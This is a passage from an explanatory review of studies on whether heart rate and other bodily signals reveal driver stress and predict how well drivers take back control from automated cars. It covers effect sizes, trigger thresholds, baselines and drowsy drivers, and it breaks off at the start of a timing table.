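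With valence separated out, arousal had no significant effect on any of the four measures. It came closest for acceleration (p = .08), but there the more aroused drivers were the smoother ones. Drivers who felt happy and excited had the lowest jerk in the table, and those in an unpleasant, highly aroused mood had the highest. A trigger based on arousal alone would treat both groups in the same way. (The gap between those two rows deserves some caution, because the interaction between valence and arousal was not significant.)

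As Du and colleagues had predicted, arousal didn't make people faster either, although earlier experiments on manual driving had found that arousing pictures or music sped up reactions to a braking car. Arousal may help drivers in manual control because they have to notice the hazard unaided, whereas a takeover request prompts every driver to look up immediately.

A smooth takeover isn't necessarily safe. Mood had no significant effect on the shortest time to collision, which was slightly longer on average when drivers were in an unpleasant mood. Du and colleagues suspect that upset drivers braked abruptly, which is uncomfortable but can keep the car further from the roadworks. The averages exclude the five takeovers that ended in a crash, because the researchers recorded no time to collision for them.

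Du and colleagues suggest that a car could respond to a driver's negative mood by helping the driver manage it, or by delaying or avoiding the handover. Heart rate would be a poor trigger for these responses, because their advice depends on valence (whether the mood is positive or negative). The car in their experiment could not have delayed the handover, because it was four seconds away from something it could not handle.

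### Heart rate before and after the warning

To decide whether to postpone a takeover request, a car's software needs a signal, available before the request, that predicts a poor takeover. Agrawal and Peeta (2021), in *Evaluating the impacts of situational awareness and mental stress on takeover performance*, looked for such a signal in 134 drivers, the largest sample in any of these experiments. They scored each takeover on an index combining several measures of driving. They tested whether the score depended on heart rate and HRV just before the request, on how much each changed afterwards, or on how much the driver had been looking at the road.

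The more a driver's heart rate rose after the warning, the worse the takeover was. No other measure had a significant effect, including heart rate and heart rate variability before the warning and the eye measures.

The heart rate rose while people were taking over, so it may have been a result of bad takeovers rather than a cause. A driver who nearly hits something will probably have a faster pulse afterwards. Either way, the rise comes too late to be used to postpone the takeover request.

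Alrefaie, Summerskill and Jackson (2019), in *In a heart beat*, were more optimistic about bodily signals. While a simulated car drove itself, their 33 participants dealt with email, played twenty questions or did nothing. Heart rate and pupil size correlated strongly with how fast people responded to the takeover request. They also correlated strongly with two new measures of takeover quality, the average percentage change in the car's speed and in its heading after the request. In a doctoral thesis on the same work, *Prediction of Drivers’ Performance in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Alrefaie (2019) sorted drivers into low, medium and high risk using data from before they responded. Alrefaie proposes that cars could change the timing of the transfer to suit the driver's state.

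However, the emails and guessing games in the experiment created mental workload, and nobody was deliberately put under stress. These tasks also had only a small influence on response time, so it is hard to say what the heart data were measuring. All the participants were between 20 and 30, and Alrefaie calls for more research on whether age, experience of automated vehicles and traffic density would affect the predictions. The quality measures also have a weakness, because a driver who slows from 100 to 70 km/h on seeing an obstacle shows a large percentage change in speed but may have done exactly the right thing.

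Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring How Physio-Psychological States Affect Drivers’ Takeover Performance in Conditional Automated Vehicles*, investigated why bodily signals might predict takeover performance. Each of their 42 drivers took over 21 times, with ten seconds of warning, after doing a memory, arithmetic or spatial task or no task. The researchers recorded heart activity, breathing, skin conductance and eye movements for the two minutes before each request, and asked the drivers about their workload and their trust in the automation. They analysed the 812 usable takeovers with a structural equation model, which estimates many links at once and can separate a direct link between heart activity and performance from an indirect one, such as a link through workload.

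No bodily signal had a direct link to takeover time or quality. Heart activity was related to takeover time only through workload. When the heart measure was one standard deviation lower, workload was 0.101 standard deviations higher, and each standard deviation of workload went with a takeover time 0.202 standard deviations longer. The indirect effect is the product of the two:

−0.101 × 0.202 ≈ −0.02

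If takeover times had a standard deviation of one second (an invented figure), a large difference in heart activity would correspond to a delay of about 20 milliseconds. At 110 km/h, the speed limit in the experiment, a car travels about 60 centimetres in that time. Skin conductance was also related to takeover quality through trust, but the effect was half as large, at −0.01.

The "heart activity" in this model consists of four measures of HRV. Wang and colleagues dropped heart rate itself because it didn't fit well with the other four, so their result doesn't directly test a trigger based on beats per minute. It does suggest why a correlation between heart data and takeovers might be fragile. If heart activity reflects workload, and workload affects takeover time, the correlation depends on what the driver is doing.

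The conflict with Alrefaie and colleagues may come partly from the different tasks and measures. They estimated response time using 30-second windows of data, for instance, while Wang and colleagues averaged over 120 seconds. But the two larger experiments found little or nothing in the heart signal before a request, and none of the three deliberately stressed drivers. Together they give little support for a system that would postpone a takeover because the driver's pulse is high.

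### The road affects both driver and driving

Even a strong, repeatable correlation between arousal and bad takeovers wouldn't show that arousal caused them. A difficult situation can both raise the driver's arousal and make the takeover harder, which would produce a correlation even if arousal had no effect on driving.

*Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving* (Du, Yang and Zhou, 2020) measured how 102 drivers' bodies responded to takeover requests in different situations. The drivers did an easy or a hard memory task until the car asked them to take over, with either four or seven seconds of warning. The road had either no oncoming traffic or 15 oncoming vehicles per kilometre. The shorter warning produced a larger skin response, which peaked about five seconds after the alarm. Heart rate rose by at least two beats per minute in 48 per cent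 of takeovers with heavy traffic (164 of 341), compared with 38 per cent of those without oncoming traffic (129 of 342).

These effects were real but small, and the average size of the heart-rate change did not differ significantly between conditions. In about a quarter of all takeovers, heart rate fell by two beats or more. Arousal clearly depended on the road and the warning, but it had almost no relationship with how well drivers thought they had done. After each takeover, they rated their own performance from 0 to 100, and these ratings had a correlation of −0.05 with the change in heart rate and −0.04 to −0.06 with the skin response. People are imperfect judges of their own driving, so this can't settle whether arousal harmed it.

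*Behavioral and Physiological Responses to Takeovers in Different Scenarios* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest demonstration. Half of the 40 drivers had to change lanes to avoid an obstacle, and the other half had to stay in lane around a curve. Each driver did this on city roads at 35 mph and on highways at 60 mph. The car always issued the takeover request 100 metres before the obstacle or curve, the assumed range of its sensors. This gave drivers 6.4 seconds in the city and 3.7 seconds on the highway. The highway curves were gentler than the city ones.

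| Takeover | Peak acceleration | Shortest time to collision | Average skin response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change lanes, city | 3.44 m/s² | 1.63 s | 0.29 µS |
| Change lanes, highway | 6.56 m/s² | 0.41 s | 0.43 µS |
| Follow curve, city | 3.79 m/s² | Not applicable | 0.31 µS |
| Follow curve, highway | 2.70 m/s² | Not applicable | 0.21 µS |

The highway made takeovers harsher and skin responses larger when drivers had to change lanes, but it made takeovers gentler and skin responses smaller on curves. Across the four rows, the correlation between skin response and peak acceleration is about 0.97. Even a calm driver with 3.7 seconds to get around a stranded vehicle at 60 mph would have to swerve or brake hard, so this correlation doesn't show that arousal causes rough driving.

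This doesn't prove that arousal is harmless, since the highway lane change may have been difficult partly because it raised drivers' arousal. Testing this requires changing the driver's state while keeping the road the same, as Liu and the film experiment did. Those two experiments are therefore stronger evidence than any correlation, but they partly disagree. Liu found harm from high stress, while the film experiment showed harm from unpleasantness but none from arousal. The results are compatible if Liu's drivers did worse because they felt bad rather than because they were highly aroused.

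The driver's activity before a takeover can have the same effect as the road. In *Driver Takeover Performance Under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 18 drivers listen to music, watch videos or summarise news aloud. Drivers had lower RMSSD, a measure of HRV, and took longer to take over when summarising news than when listening to music. The researchers interpret the heart data as physiological stress. Workload is at least as likely an explanation, because someone who is reading and talking needs time to stop, whether or not they are stressed, and talking itself affects the heartbeat.

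In that experiment, drivers also took over more slowly in the city than on the highway, a difference of 0.68 standard deviations based on 12 usable participants. But in the 2024 experiment, drivers reacted faster to city curves than to highway ones. Road type alone is therefore too crude to predict how a takeover will go, because that depends on how soon the driver has to act and how much there is to take in.

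Personality may also affect both heart rate and steering. *Differences in driver takeover performance and physiological responses in conditionally automated driving* (2024) describes an experiment in which 42 drivers watched upsetting film clips before taking over. Emotional instability, measured by questionnaire, had a significant effect on both heart rate and sideways control of the car. If one driver has a faster pulse than another and steers worse, the difference could reflect their temperaments rather than how stressed they are at the time.

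### When the warning is the stressor

A takeover request may have to interrupt a driver absorbed in a film, and a louder or harsher request should do so faster. Kraut, in *Effects of User Interface Assertiveness on Acute Stress and Performance*, describes the concern that an intense warning will also startle the driver into braking dangerously. The warning itself would then cause the stress that makes the takeover go badly.

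In *Assertive Takeover Requests*, Kraut, Motnikar and colleagues (2023) compared assertive and non-assertive signals telling drivers to take over, using a simulator at the Austrian Institute of Technology. They measured driving, stress and the drivers' opinions, both immediately and over a longer period. Drivers reacted faster and braked harder after the assertive signal, but the researchers found no other difference. They cautiously suggest that assertive signals might be preferable.

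Stronger braking is good if there is an obstacle ahead and bad if a lorry is close behind. The experiment offers only limited reassurance about stress, because the measures of stress did not differ either, so the assertive signal may not have been very stressful. It does show that designers can get faster reactions from a more forceful signal without measurably upsetting the driver.

Hu and Hu (2024) changed drivers' stress by varying the frequency of the warning sound, and estimated acute stress from bodily signals. Stress was proportional to the frequency raised to a fixed exponent, but frequency had no significant effect on takeover performance. People with higher stress turned the steering wheel faster, but their takeover times were no different. Fast steering could be a sign of panic or of a prompt response to an emergency, so on its own it is weak evidence that stress makes takeovers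 worse.

Time pressure is harder to remove through design than an unpleasant sound. It is worst in emergency takeovers, which Kerautret, Dabic and Navarro (2023) studied in *Exploration of driver stress when resuming control from highly automated driving*. In these takeovers, the driver encounters the alarm and the danger almost together, so a racing heart in the next few seconds could be a response to either.

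A car's own alarm could set off a heart-rate trigger. If the driver's pulse jumps when an urgent alarm sounds and they grab the wheel, the trigger would return control to an automated system that had just reached its limit.

### How much worse are the takeovers?

If stress does harm takeovers, it mostly affects how well people control the car, not how soon they start. This is a problem for any system that rates takeovers by reaction time. Wang and colleagues found no association between takeover time and takeover quality, so drivers can control the car well or badly however quickly they take over.

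Nearly every team measures takeover quality differently. Liu reports lane keeping, Du and colleagues used acceleration and jerk in their film experiment, Agrawal and Peeta combined several measures into an index, and Alrefaie and colleagues created two of their own. Du and colleagues complain that this variety makes earlier findings hard to summarise. It also makes conflicting results hard to interpret, since stress could worsen steering without affecting braking.

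Statistical significance doesn't measure danger. In the 2024 experiment, drivers kept their lane significantly less well on highways than in the city (p = .028), but the standard error of the car's lane position differed by only about two millimetres, on lanes 3.6 metres wide. The cars wandered by more than this, because a standard error shrinks as a computer records more positions. We can't tell from the word "significantly" whether Liu's drivers drifted by a few centimetres or halfway into the next lane.

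Drivers' mood affected takeovers less than the type of road did. In the film experiment, average peak acceleration differed by about 1.5 m/s² between unpleasant and pleasant moods. In the 2024 experiment, it differed by about 3.1 m/s² between highway and city lane changes, and the shortest time to collision fell from 1.63 seconds to 0.41. The two experiments used different simulators and hazards, so the comparison is only rough. Still, giving drivers three more seconds of warning would probably do more for safety than improving their mood.

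Crashes are the most important outcome, but these experiments are much too small to compare crash rates with and without stress. The film experiment had five crashes in about 120 takeovers, or roughly 4 per cent. If stress doubled that rate to 8 per cent, researchers would need about 550 takeovers with stress and another 550 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase, by the usual sample-size formula. That is around nine times as many takeovers as the film experiment had. Small studies that find no effect on safety therefore can't rule out one that would matter a great deal on public roads.

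Some evidence from real driving is alarming. Du and colleagues cite an analysis of naturalistic data in which drivers in states such as anger, sadness or agitation had 9.8 times the risk of a crash. These people were driving manually, and the data are observational, so they can't show how much of the added risk the emotion itself caused. A furious argument with a passenger can take a driver's eyes off the road as well as raise their pulse, and another driver's dangerous manoeuvre can cause both the anger and the crash. Even so, the added risk is so large that it would be rash to conclude from a few simulator experiments that strong emotion hardly matters.

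### Fear without danger

Simulator drivers know they can't get hurt. Du and colleagues list this as a limitation of the 2024 experiment, and it applies to the other experiments too. A stressed participant may be anxious about a test or sad about a film character, but is not afraid of dying. The film experiment ran on a desktop simulator with a 32-inch monitor, which probably made the danger seem even less real.

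The source of a driver's stress could matter as much as its strength. A driver upset by a film can stop thinking about it when the alarm sounds, but one frightened of the lorry ahead will become more frightened on looking up. Fear of the lorry also directs attention to the hazard, however. Experiments that induce stress with something unrelated to driving could therefore underestimate or overestimate the harm that fear does on the road.

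In the film experiment, people rated how the clips had made them feel only after they had taken over, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that the takeover itself might have affected these ratings. A driver who had just swerved wildly around a cyclist might well remember the film as more unpleasant, which would link bad moods to rough driving even if the mood had no effect on the driving. The researchers recommend taking bodily measures before the takeover instead, but these would measure arousal better than valence, the part that seemed to matter.

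Most participants were also young. The average age was 21 in the film experiment and 23 in the same group's two later experiments, all of which used university students. Wang and colleagues' drivers averaged 35, and none was older than 53. Young students may react faster than older drivers but have less driving experience, so it is hard to guess whether stress would impair older drivers more or less.

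Researchers cannot ethically terrify drivers on a motorway to see how well they take over control. Du and colleagues propose testing drivers on a closed track with fake obstacles, which would at least put them in a real moving car. To isolate the effect of stress, researchers would have to give every driver the same obstacle and the same warning, and choose at random which drivers to stress beforehand. Even then, the drivers would know that the test was designed to keep them from getting hurt.

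## Does heart rate tell stress apart from other states?

Heart rate does not distinguish stress from other states very well. Stress raises drivers' heart rates on average, but the rise is small compared with the ordinary differences between people. Mental effort, movement or waking from a nap can raise heart rate just as much. The link between stress and heart rate looks weakest in cars that drive themselves, where a trigger would have the least other evidence available.

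### Sensitivity and specificity

A measure is sensitive to stress if it changes when people become stressed, and specific to stress if it changes only then. Heart rate could easily be sensitive to stress without being specific to it.

A trigger's sensitivity is the percentage of stressed drivers it detects, and its specificity is the percentage of unstressed drivers it leaves alone. It is easy to make either one high by itself. A trigger set at 40 beats per minute would detect every stressed driver, but it would also react to nearly everybody else. One set at 180 would almost never react to a calm driver, but it would also miss almost every stressed one. A useful trigger needs both high sensitivity and high specificity at the same threshold, because a car that misses most stressed drivers doesn't protect them, and drivers will soon switch off a system that keeps reacting when coffee raises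 their heart rate.

Most experiments test only whether heart rate is sensitive to stress. Researchers compare people's heart rates during a stressful drive and an easy one. This can't show whether heart rate is specific to stress, because the experiments don't include people whose hearts are racing for another reason.

### The average effect of stress

Kerautret and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis of 26 papers, published before February 2021, that compared high-stress with low-stress driving. The papers covered nine bodily measures. To put the results on one scale, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread), with a correction for small samples. If drivers' heart rates have a standard deviation of 12 beats per minute, a g of 0.42 means that stress adds about five beats per minute.

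| Measure | Comparisons | Drivers | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 25 | 501 | 0.42 | 0.14 to 0.69 |
| Pupil diameter | 3 | 83 | 0.46 | 0.02 to 0.90 |
| Electrodermal activity | 7 | 187 | 0.96 | −0.05 to 1.98 |
| RMSSD | 6 | 101 | −0.06 | −0.34 to 0.22 |
| Breathing rate | 7 | 156 | −0.27 | −0.76 to 0.22 |

Heart rate rose significantly under stress. RMSSD, which should fall, barely changed. EDA had the largest average effect in the table, but results varied so much between experiments that the confidence interval just includes zero. Kerautret and colleagues warn against concluding that EDA or RMSSD is insensitive to stress, because so few experiments measured either.

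The heart-rate results varied a lot too. By the usual statistic, about 75 per cent of that variation reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance. The drivers' age and gender didn't explain it, and neither did whether they were in a simulator or a real car. Kerautret and colleagues suspect that the results varied because the experiments used different ways to make people stressed.

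The effect of stress on heart rate was g = 0.47 in manual driving and 0.09 in fully automated driving. The automated figure comes from only three comparisons, with 44 drivers in total, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .38). It may also be real. Kerautret and colleagues suggest that people may find being driven less stressful than driving, or that the events researchers use to stress manual drivers demand more thought and movement. They also suggest that heart rate may be a poor indicator of stress in a car that drives itself.

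The meta-analysis probably makes heart rate look like a better measure of stress than it is. Kerautret and colleagues left out experiments that stressed people through cold, pain, illness, or long or monotonous drives. Those exclusions make sense in a review of psychological stress, but real drivers get cold, sore and tired, and a system in a car has to work for them too. Stressful drives are also usually harder, so part of the 0.42 may come from mental workload.

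### What an effect of 0.42 can detect

An effect size measures how far apart two averages are, but a designer needs to know how many drivers the trigger would classify correctly. Converting one into the other requires assuming that calm and stressed drivers' heart rates are both normally distributed with the same spread, and that the average is g standard deviations higher for stressed drivers.

Now pick one stressed driver and one calm driver at random. On average their heart rates differ by g standard deviations. The standard deviation of that difference is √2 times larger than for a single driver, because both people vary. The chance that the stressed driver has the faster heart is therefore

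AUC = Φ(g ÷ √2)

where Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given value. AUC stands for "area under the curve", and it runs from 0.5 for a coin toss to 1 for perfect separation. With g = 0.42, it is Φ(0.30), or about 0.62. With g = 0.09, the figure for fully automated driving, it is about 0.53.

A trigger also needs a threshold. Suppose calm drivers average 76 beats per minute, stressed drivers average 81, and both groups have a standard deviation of 12. To flag no more than 5 per cent of calm drivers, the threshold must be 1.645 standard deviations above their average, at about 96. The two averages are only 0.42 standard deviations apart, so this threshold would flag 1 − Φ(1.645 − 0.42), or 11 per cent, of stressed drivers.

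| Calm drivers flagged by mistake | Stressed drivers caught, manual and automated combined (g = 0.42) | Stressed drivers caught, fully automated only (g = 0.09) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 6% |
| 20% | 34% | 23% |
| 50% | 66% | 54% |

In the automated column, the trigger does little better than flagging people at random.

An average of 0.42 may also be a bad guide to any particular car, because the experiments differed so much. A prediction interval estimates where the result of a new experiment would fall. It combines the variance between experiments (0.34) with the uncertainty in the average itself (a standard error of 0.14), and for 25 comparisons the multiplier is 2.07:

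0.42 ± 2.07 × √(0.34 + 0.14²) ≈ −0.8 to 1.7

At the top of that range, a trigger with 5 per cent false alarms would catch about half of stressed drivers. If true effects follow a normal distribution, they would be negative in roughly a quarter of settings. In those settings, stressed drivers would have slower hearts than calm ones, and the trigger would mostly pick out calm drivers. Simulator experiments described by Perello-March and colleagues did find that people's heart rates fell during the most uncomfortable parts of an automated drive.

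### Comparing drivers with themselves

These figures arguably understate what a well-designed trigger could do. Kerautret and colleagues worked from the average and spread of heart rates in each condition, so differences between people, such as resting rates of 55 and 85 beats per minute, count as noise. A car that has recorded its driver's usual heart rate can subtract it, which removes most of this noise.

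In *80 MPH and out-of-the-loop*, Biondi, Lohani and colleagues had people drive a Tesla 63 miles along a Utah motorway into the desert and back, one way manually and the other with Autopilot, its partial automation, switched on. Heart rates averaged 75.0 beats per minute in manual driving and 72.1 under Autopilot. Individuals differed by much more than that, with a standard deviation of about 9, so the two conditions were only 0.32 standard deviations apart. A randomly chosen manual driver would have a faster heart rate than a randomly chosen Autopilot driver 59 per cent of the time.

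The separation between manual driving and Autopilot was three times as large when each driver's heart rate was compared with their own. Biondi and colleagues report a paired t-value of 3.28 for 12 people. Dividing it by √12 gives an average change of 0.95 standard deviations of the individual changes. If those changes are normally distributed, about 83 per cent of drivers would have a faster heart rate in manual driving than under Autopilot.

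If it did the same for stress, the effect size would rise from 0.42 to about 1.26 and the AUC from 0.62 to 0.81. A trigger with 5 per cent false alarms would then catch 35 per cent of stressed drivers, up from 11 per cent. That is a big improvement, but the trigger would still miss nearly two thirds of them. The estimate is also optimistic, because Biondi and colleagues averaged each person's heart rate over most of an hour, and a trigger that has to act within half a minute would have much noisier data. They also had to discard the heart data of 10 of their 22 volunteers because of recording problems.

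### Which baseline?

Resting heart rate is probably a bad baseline for a trigger that compares drivers with themselves. In November 2026, the computer scientist Ioannis Pavlidis of the University of Houston and his colleagues published a study in *npj Digital Public Health* that followed people with wearable sensors for a week, as reported by Dockrill (2026) in *Driving a Car May Exert a Hidden Effect on Your Heart*. According to StudyFinds' *Why The Work Commute May Be Harder On The Heart* (2026), drivers' hearts beat faster than at rest for nearly all of a drive. The Israeli news site ynet's *גם אתם מבלים שעות בפקקים?* (2026) adds that this happens even on calm, routine drives, and that heart rate stays raised for longer than in other seated activities. A trigger that treated any rise above the resting rate as stress would be active for almost the whole journey.

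Using the start of the drive as the baseline avoids this. Lohani, Cooper and colleagues (2021) did so in *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands*, a larger follow-up to the Tesla experiment by some of the same researchers. They had 71 people aged 21 to 64 drive four partially automated cars (a Cadillac, a Nissan, a Tesla and a Volvo) on two interstate highways. Each session lasted about 20 minutes, and the researchers subtracted the average of the first two minutes from the rest. Heart rate, RMSSD and reaction time did not differ between manual and partially automated driving, and heart rate stayed within about one beat per minute of the baseline in both.

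Lohani and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two models predict the data. For heart rate it was 0.0002, so the data favoured the model without automation by about 5,000 to 1. However, the rival model allowed the effect of automation to differ by age group and car. A Bayes factor penalises that flexibility, so the odds against one small, uniform effect would be less extreme. If the car was already steering itself in the first two minutes, subtracting them would also have hidden any steady difference between the modes.

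The two experiments also differed in how easily drivers could become drowsy. Biondi and colleagues asked drivers to respond to a buzzing motor on the arm only once every five minutes, on a road that carries about 9,000 vehicles a day, and videos show some of them yawning. The drivers took 1,068 milliseconds to respond under Autopilot and 879 in manual driving. In the larger experiment, the motor buzzed every three to five seconds and one of the highways carries 175,000 vehicles a day, which would keep most people awake in either automated or manual driving.

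Even a baseline taken on the road can go out of date. In *Acclimatizing to automation*, Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues (2019) recorded nine experienced drivers using Autopilot on English motorways for about half an hour in each direction. Average heart rate fell from 71.1 beats per minute on the way out to 66.4 on the way back, with a drop in eight of the nine drivers. Autopilot was on in both directions, so the change presumably came from getting used to the car and the experiment. The drop of 4.7 beats was larger than the difference Biondi and colleagues found between Autopilot and manual driving, and about as large as the five beats that stress adds in the example above. With only nine people and no manual drive for comparison, Heikoop and colleagues didn't run significance tests. A trigger that kept using a baseline from the first drive would have missed a stress response of about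 five beats on the second.

Their table of individual results also shows that a heart-rate threshold shared by all drivers can flag the wrong one. The driver with the fastest heart rate on the way out, 99 beats per minute, rated the workload at 18 per cent and reported less distress than before setting off. The driver with the highest workload rating, 45 per cent, reported more distress than before and had a heart rate of 60.

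### A racing heart in a drowsy driver

Even if a car had a perfect, up-to-date baseline for its driver's heart rate, a rise above it could mean something very different from ordinary stress, as an experiment on sleeping drivers shows.

In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) told 24 people to sleep no more than four hours, then tested them the next evening in a driving simulator in Würzburg. When the simulated car took over, the seat reclined to 45 degrees. On three drives, people could sleep for 20, 40 or 60 minutes. On a fourth, which lasted five minutes, they stayed awake and listened to a podcast. Then an alarm sounded, the seat rose, and a voice told them to take over within 30 seconds. They took 16 seconds on average, on a straight country road with no traffic, and then drove through a town for five to ten minutes.

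An expert determined from brain activity, recorded by electrodes on the scalp, whether each person was awake, in light sleep or in deeper sleep during the 30 seconds before the alarm. The alarm woke people from deeper sleep 37 times and from light sleep 10 times, and they were already awake 44 times. Afterwards they rated how sleepy they felt.

| State just before the alarm | Heart rate during the takeover | First 30 seconds of driving | Next 30 seconds | Slow brain waves during the takeover |
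|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | 88.0 | 91.5 | 84.4 | 34.9 |
| Light sleep | 85.8 | 88.9 | 84.5 | 42.3 |
| Deeper sleep | 91.7 | 104.1 | 91.0 | 64.2 |

(Heart rates are in beats per minute. The last column gives the strength of delta waves, which dominate deep sleep, in µV²/Hz.)

Heart rate was highest in people whom the alarm woke from deeper sleep. In the first 30 seconds of driving, it was 9.5 beats per minute higher than when they had already been awake (95 per cent confidence interval 5.6 to 13.4), in a model that accounted for repeated drives by the same person. By the next 30 seconds, the difference was no longer significant. Delta activity during the takeover was nearly twice as strong, so their brains were still partly asleep. They also felt sleepy, and the sleepier a person felt on a given drive, the faster their heart tended to beat (r = 0.36). In an earlier analysis of the same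 drives, Tomzig and colleagues found that people made more driving errors after waking from deeper sleep.

The sleepers had both a fast heart rate, which should indicate alertness, and strong delta waves, which should indicate drowsiness. A single scale of arousal can't explain that combination. Tomzig and colleagues suggest that the sleepers were drowsy but also stressed, because they had to take over a car while they could barely think and noticed that the task required more than they could manage. Consistent with this, a faster kind of brain wave that often accompanies mental effort became stronger once they were driving. But the experiment had no condition in which people woke up with nothing to do, so it can't separate the stress of taking over from the effect of being woken by an alarm. Tomzig and colleagues describe their explanation as a hypothesis.

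Heart rate alone would be misleading whether waking or stress caused the rise. If waking caused it, the trigger would indicate stress that wasn't there. If stress caused it, the trigger would correctly indicate stress but miss the sleepiness, which is probably more dangerous and needs a different response. Soothing music and dimmed lights might help a panicking driver but would be a bad choice for one who is half asleep. A personal baseline wouldn't have fixed this, because the researchers were already comparing people with themselves.

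### Skin and heart signals when the car is driving

Three small experiments mildly frightened awake people in self-driving cars to see which bodily signals changed. In all three, skin signals changed more clearly than heart signals.

In *Stress Evaluation in Simulated Autonomous and Manual Driving* (Zontone, Affanni and colleagues, 2020), 13 people travelled the same 40 kilometres of simulated motorway twice, once driving manually and once with the car driving itself. Both times they met awkward overtaking, a lorry pulling out to pass another, a lane closure and a gust of side wind. When people drove, their heart rates averaged about 86 beats per minute during these events and 83 in between. When the car drove, the average was 75 both during and between events. The voltage across the skin of their hands, another form of EDA, still peaked clearly at the events when the car drove. There were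 fewer peaks than in manual driving, but they were often higher.

This matches the drop from 0.47 to 0.09 in the meta-analysis, but the two results may not be independent, because Kerautret and colleagues included two papers by Zontone's team in their analysis.

*Effects of an Unexpected and Expected Event on Older Adults' Autonomic Arousal* (Stephenson, Eimontaite and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of passengers, mostly over 60, in a real four-seat pod that moved at walking pace around a university campus. The pod appeared to drive itself, but a hidden operator steered it by remote control. On one trip it stopped abruptly when a marshal talking on the phone walked in front of it. On another it stopped where the passenger had told it to. The researchers had usable recordings from 30 people and compared the 30 seconds before each stop with the 30 seconds after it, measuring each person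 against their own average. Skin conductance rose after the unexpected stop but not after the planned one. Heart rate didn't change significantly after either. The emergency stop was probably not very frightening, since the pod was moving at only four miles an hour and passengers still rated their trust in it above 9 out of 10, so the study shows only that skin conductance registers mild alarm better than heart rate does.

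Perello-March and colleagues used a much nastier event, a simulated crash. Their 20 volunteers sat in a dark, silent simulator for four minutes, and then the simulated car drove them through suburbs and a rainy city centre. A lorry then came sideways at them at 60 miles an hour, and the car swerved into a garden fence. The researchers rescaled each person's readings to an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The size of the skin responses rose from 48 at rest to 76 during the crash, then fell to 46 during recovery. Heart rate didn't change significantly at any stage, although the change during the crash came very close (p = .050).

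RMSSD did fall, from 56 at rest to 47 in the suburbs, and Perello-March and colleagues conclude that HRV is better for tracking slow changes in perceived risk, while skin responses are better for sudden ones. The claim about skin responses has strong support, but the one about HRV is more doubtful. RMSSD differed between sitting in the dark and being driven, but it didn't change significantly between the suburbs and the busier, wetter city centre, and it was no lower in passengers who had traffic around them than in those who had none. In the period that included the crash, it averaged 48, much the same as on the uneventful suburban road.

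The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Perello-March and colleagues averaged heart data over 120 seconds and skin data over 30. Their heart reading for the "crash" therefore covered mostly recovery time, and the averaging could have hidden a brief jump in heart rate. Shorter windows might have shown a clearer heart response, but Stephenson and colleagues used 30 seconds for both signals and still found a significant change only in the skin data.

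Electrodermal activity (EDA) responds better to a fright, but it isn't specific to stress. Stephenson and colleagues note that workload, anxiety and distrust of the automation can all raise skin conductance, and that they couldn't tell which had raised it in their passengers.

### Other reasons for a fast pulse

Mental effort is probably the hardest cause to separate from stress, because drivers often experience both. Biondi and colleagues cite an experiment in which people drove while doing a memory task. As the task got harder, their average heart rate rose from 73.6 to 79.4 beats per minute, slightly more than the five beats that stress adds in the example above. In an earlier simulator experiment by Perello-March's team, a demanding mental task affected people's hearts more than a dangerous moment on the road. A passenger taking a difficult work call in a self-driving car might therefore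 look more stressed than one whose car has just had a near miss.

Physical effort can also raise heart rate. Zontone and colleagues found that heart rates were about eight beats per minute higher in manual driving than in automated driving, averaged over the whole route. They thought this was partly due to the work of steering and braking, so they left heart rate out of their stress detector. The effect of effort must depend on the road, since Lohani and colleagues found no difference between manual and partially automated driving on the interstate, where drivers hardly have to move. A trigger tuned on motorways could therefore misfire in a multi-storey car park, where drivers steer and brake more.

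Posture affects heart rate because the heart has to work harder to keep blood flowing to the brain when the body is upright. In the experiment on sleeping drivers, even people who had been awake when the alarm sounded averaged 91.5 beats per minute in the first half-minute of driving and 84.4 in the second. They had just heard the alarm, been raised by the seat from a 45-degree recline, and started driving, so it is unclear how much of the extra seven beats came from sitting up. Cars that let people recline while the automation drives will combine these three causes at every takeover.

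In a hot car, the body sends more blood to the skin to cool down, and the heart beats faster to supply it. A car can measure cabin temperature, and the Hyundai Mobis controller had a sensor for it. A designer could raise the heart rate threshold on hot days, though the right correction would vary between drivers.

Excitement is harder to allow for. Kerautret and colleagues distinguish distress, which they associate with anxiety, fear and anger, from pleasant stress, and they concentrated on distress because it matters more for safety. A heart-rate sensor can't make that distinction or tell challenge from threat, so a driver enjoying a fast mountain road and one terrified of it could have the same pulse.

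Caffeine, smoking, talking, psychiatric medicines and irregular heartbeats also influence HRV, according to Lohani and colleagues, who don't say how large the effects are. Atomoxetine, which raised heart rates in the Amsterdam experiment, is a treatment for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. If a driver takes it every day, their baseline would eventually account for it, but the baseline would be inaccurate if they started last week or forgot this morning's dose. Beta blockers, a common treatment for high blood pressure and heart disease, instead slow the heart and blunt its response to adrenaline, so a driver who takes them could be badly frightened and still have an unremarkable pulse.

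## Does the signal arrive in time, and can a car measure it well?

Heart rate responds too slowly to help in an emergency takeover. It could help a car judge a driver's state minutes before a planned takeover, if the car can measure it accurately enough. But stress adds about five beats per minute, and sensors that drivers don't have to wear are often off by more than that.

### One takeover, second by second

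Experiments allow an average of six seconds between the takeover request and the hazard, and most allow three to nine, according to the literature reviewed in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024). However, one team found that drivers understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds.

Some of the most direct measurements of when the body reacts come from *Quantifying Drivers’ Physiological Responses to Take-Over Requests in Conditionally Automated Vehicles*, by Gruden, Stojmenova Pečečnik and colleagues. In a driving simulator at the University of Ljubljana, the car asked 30 people to take over three times, once because a pedestrian ran into the road. For each signal, the researchers calculated the average and standard deviation over the minute before the request. They counted a response as starting when the signal first moved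 more than one standard deviation from that average, and ending when it came back to within a quarter of a standard deviation of its overall average.

The table below combines their results with steering and speed data from the 2024 paper. That paper's times start at the takeover, so the table adds two seconds to them for the driver to react.

| Seconds after the request | What happens, on average |
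|---|---|
| 0 | The alarm sounds |
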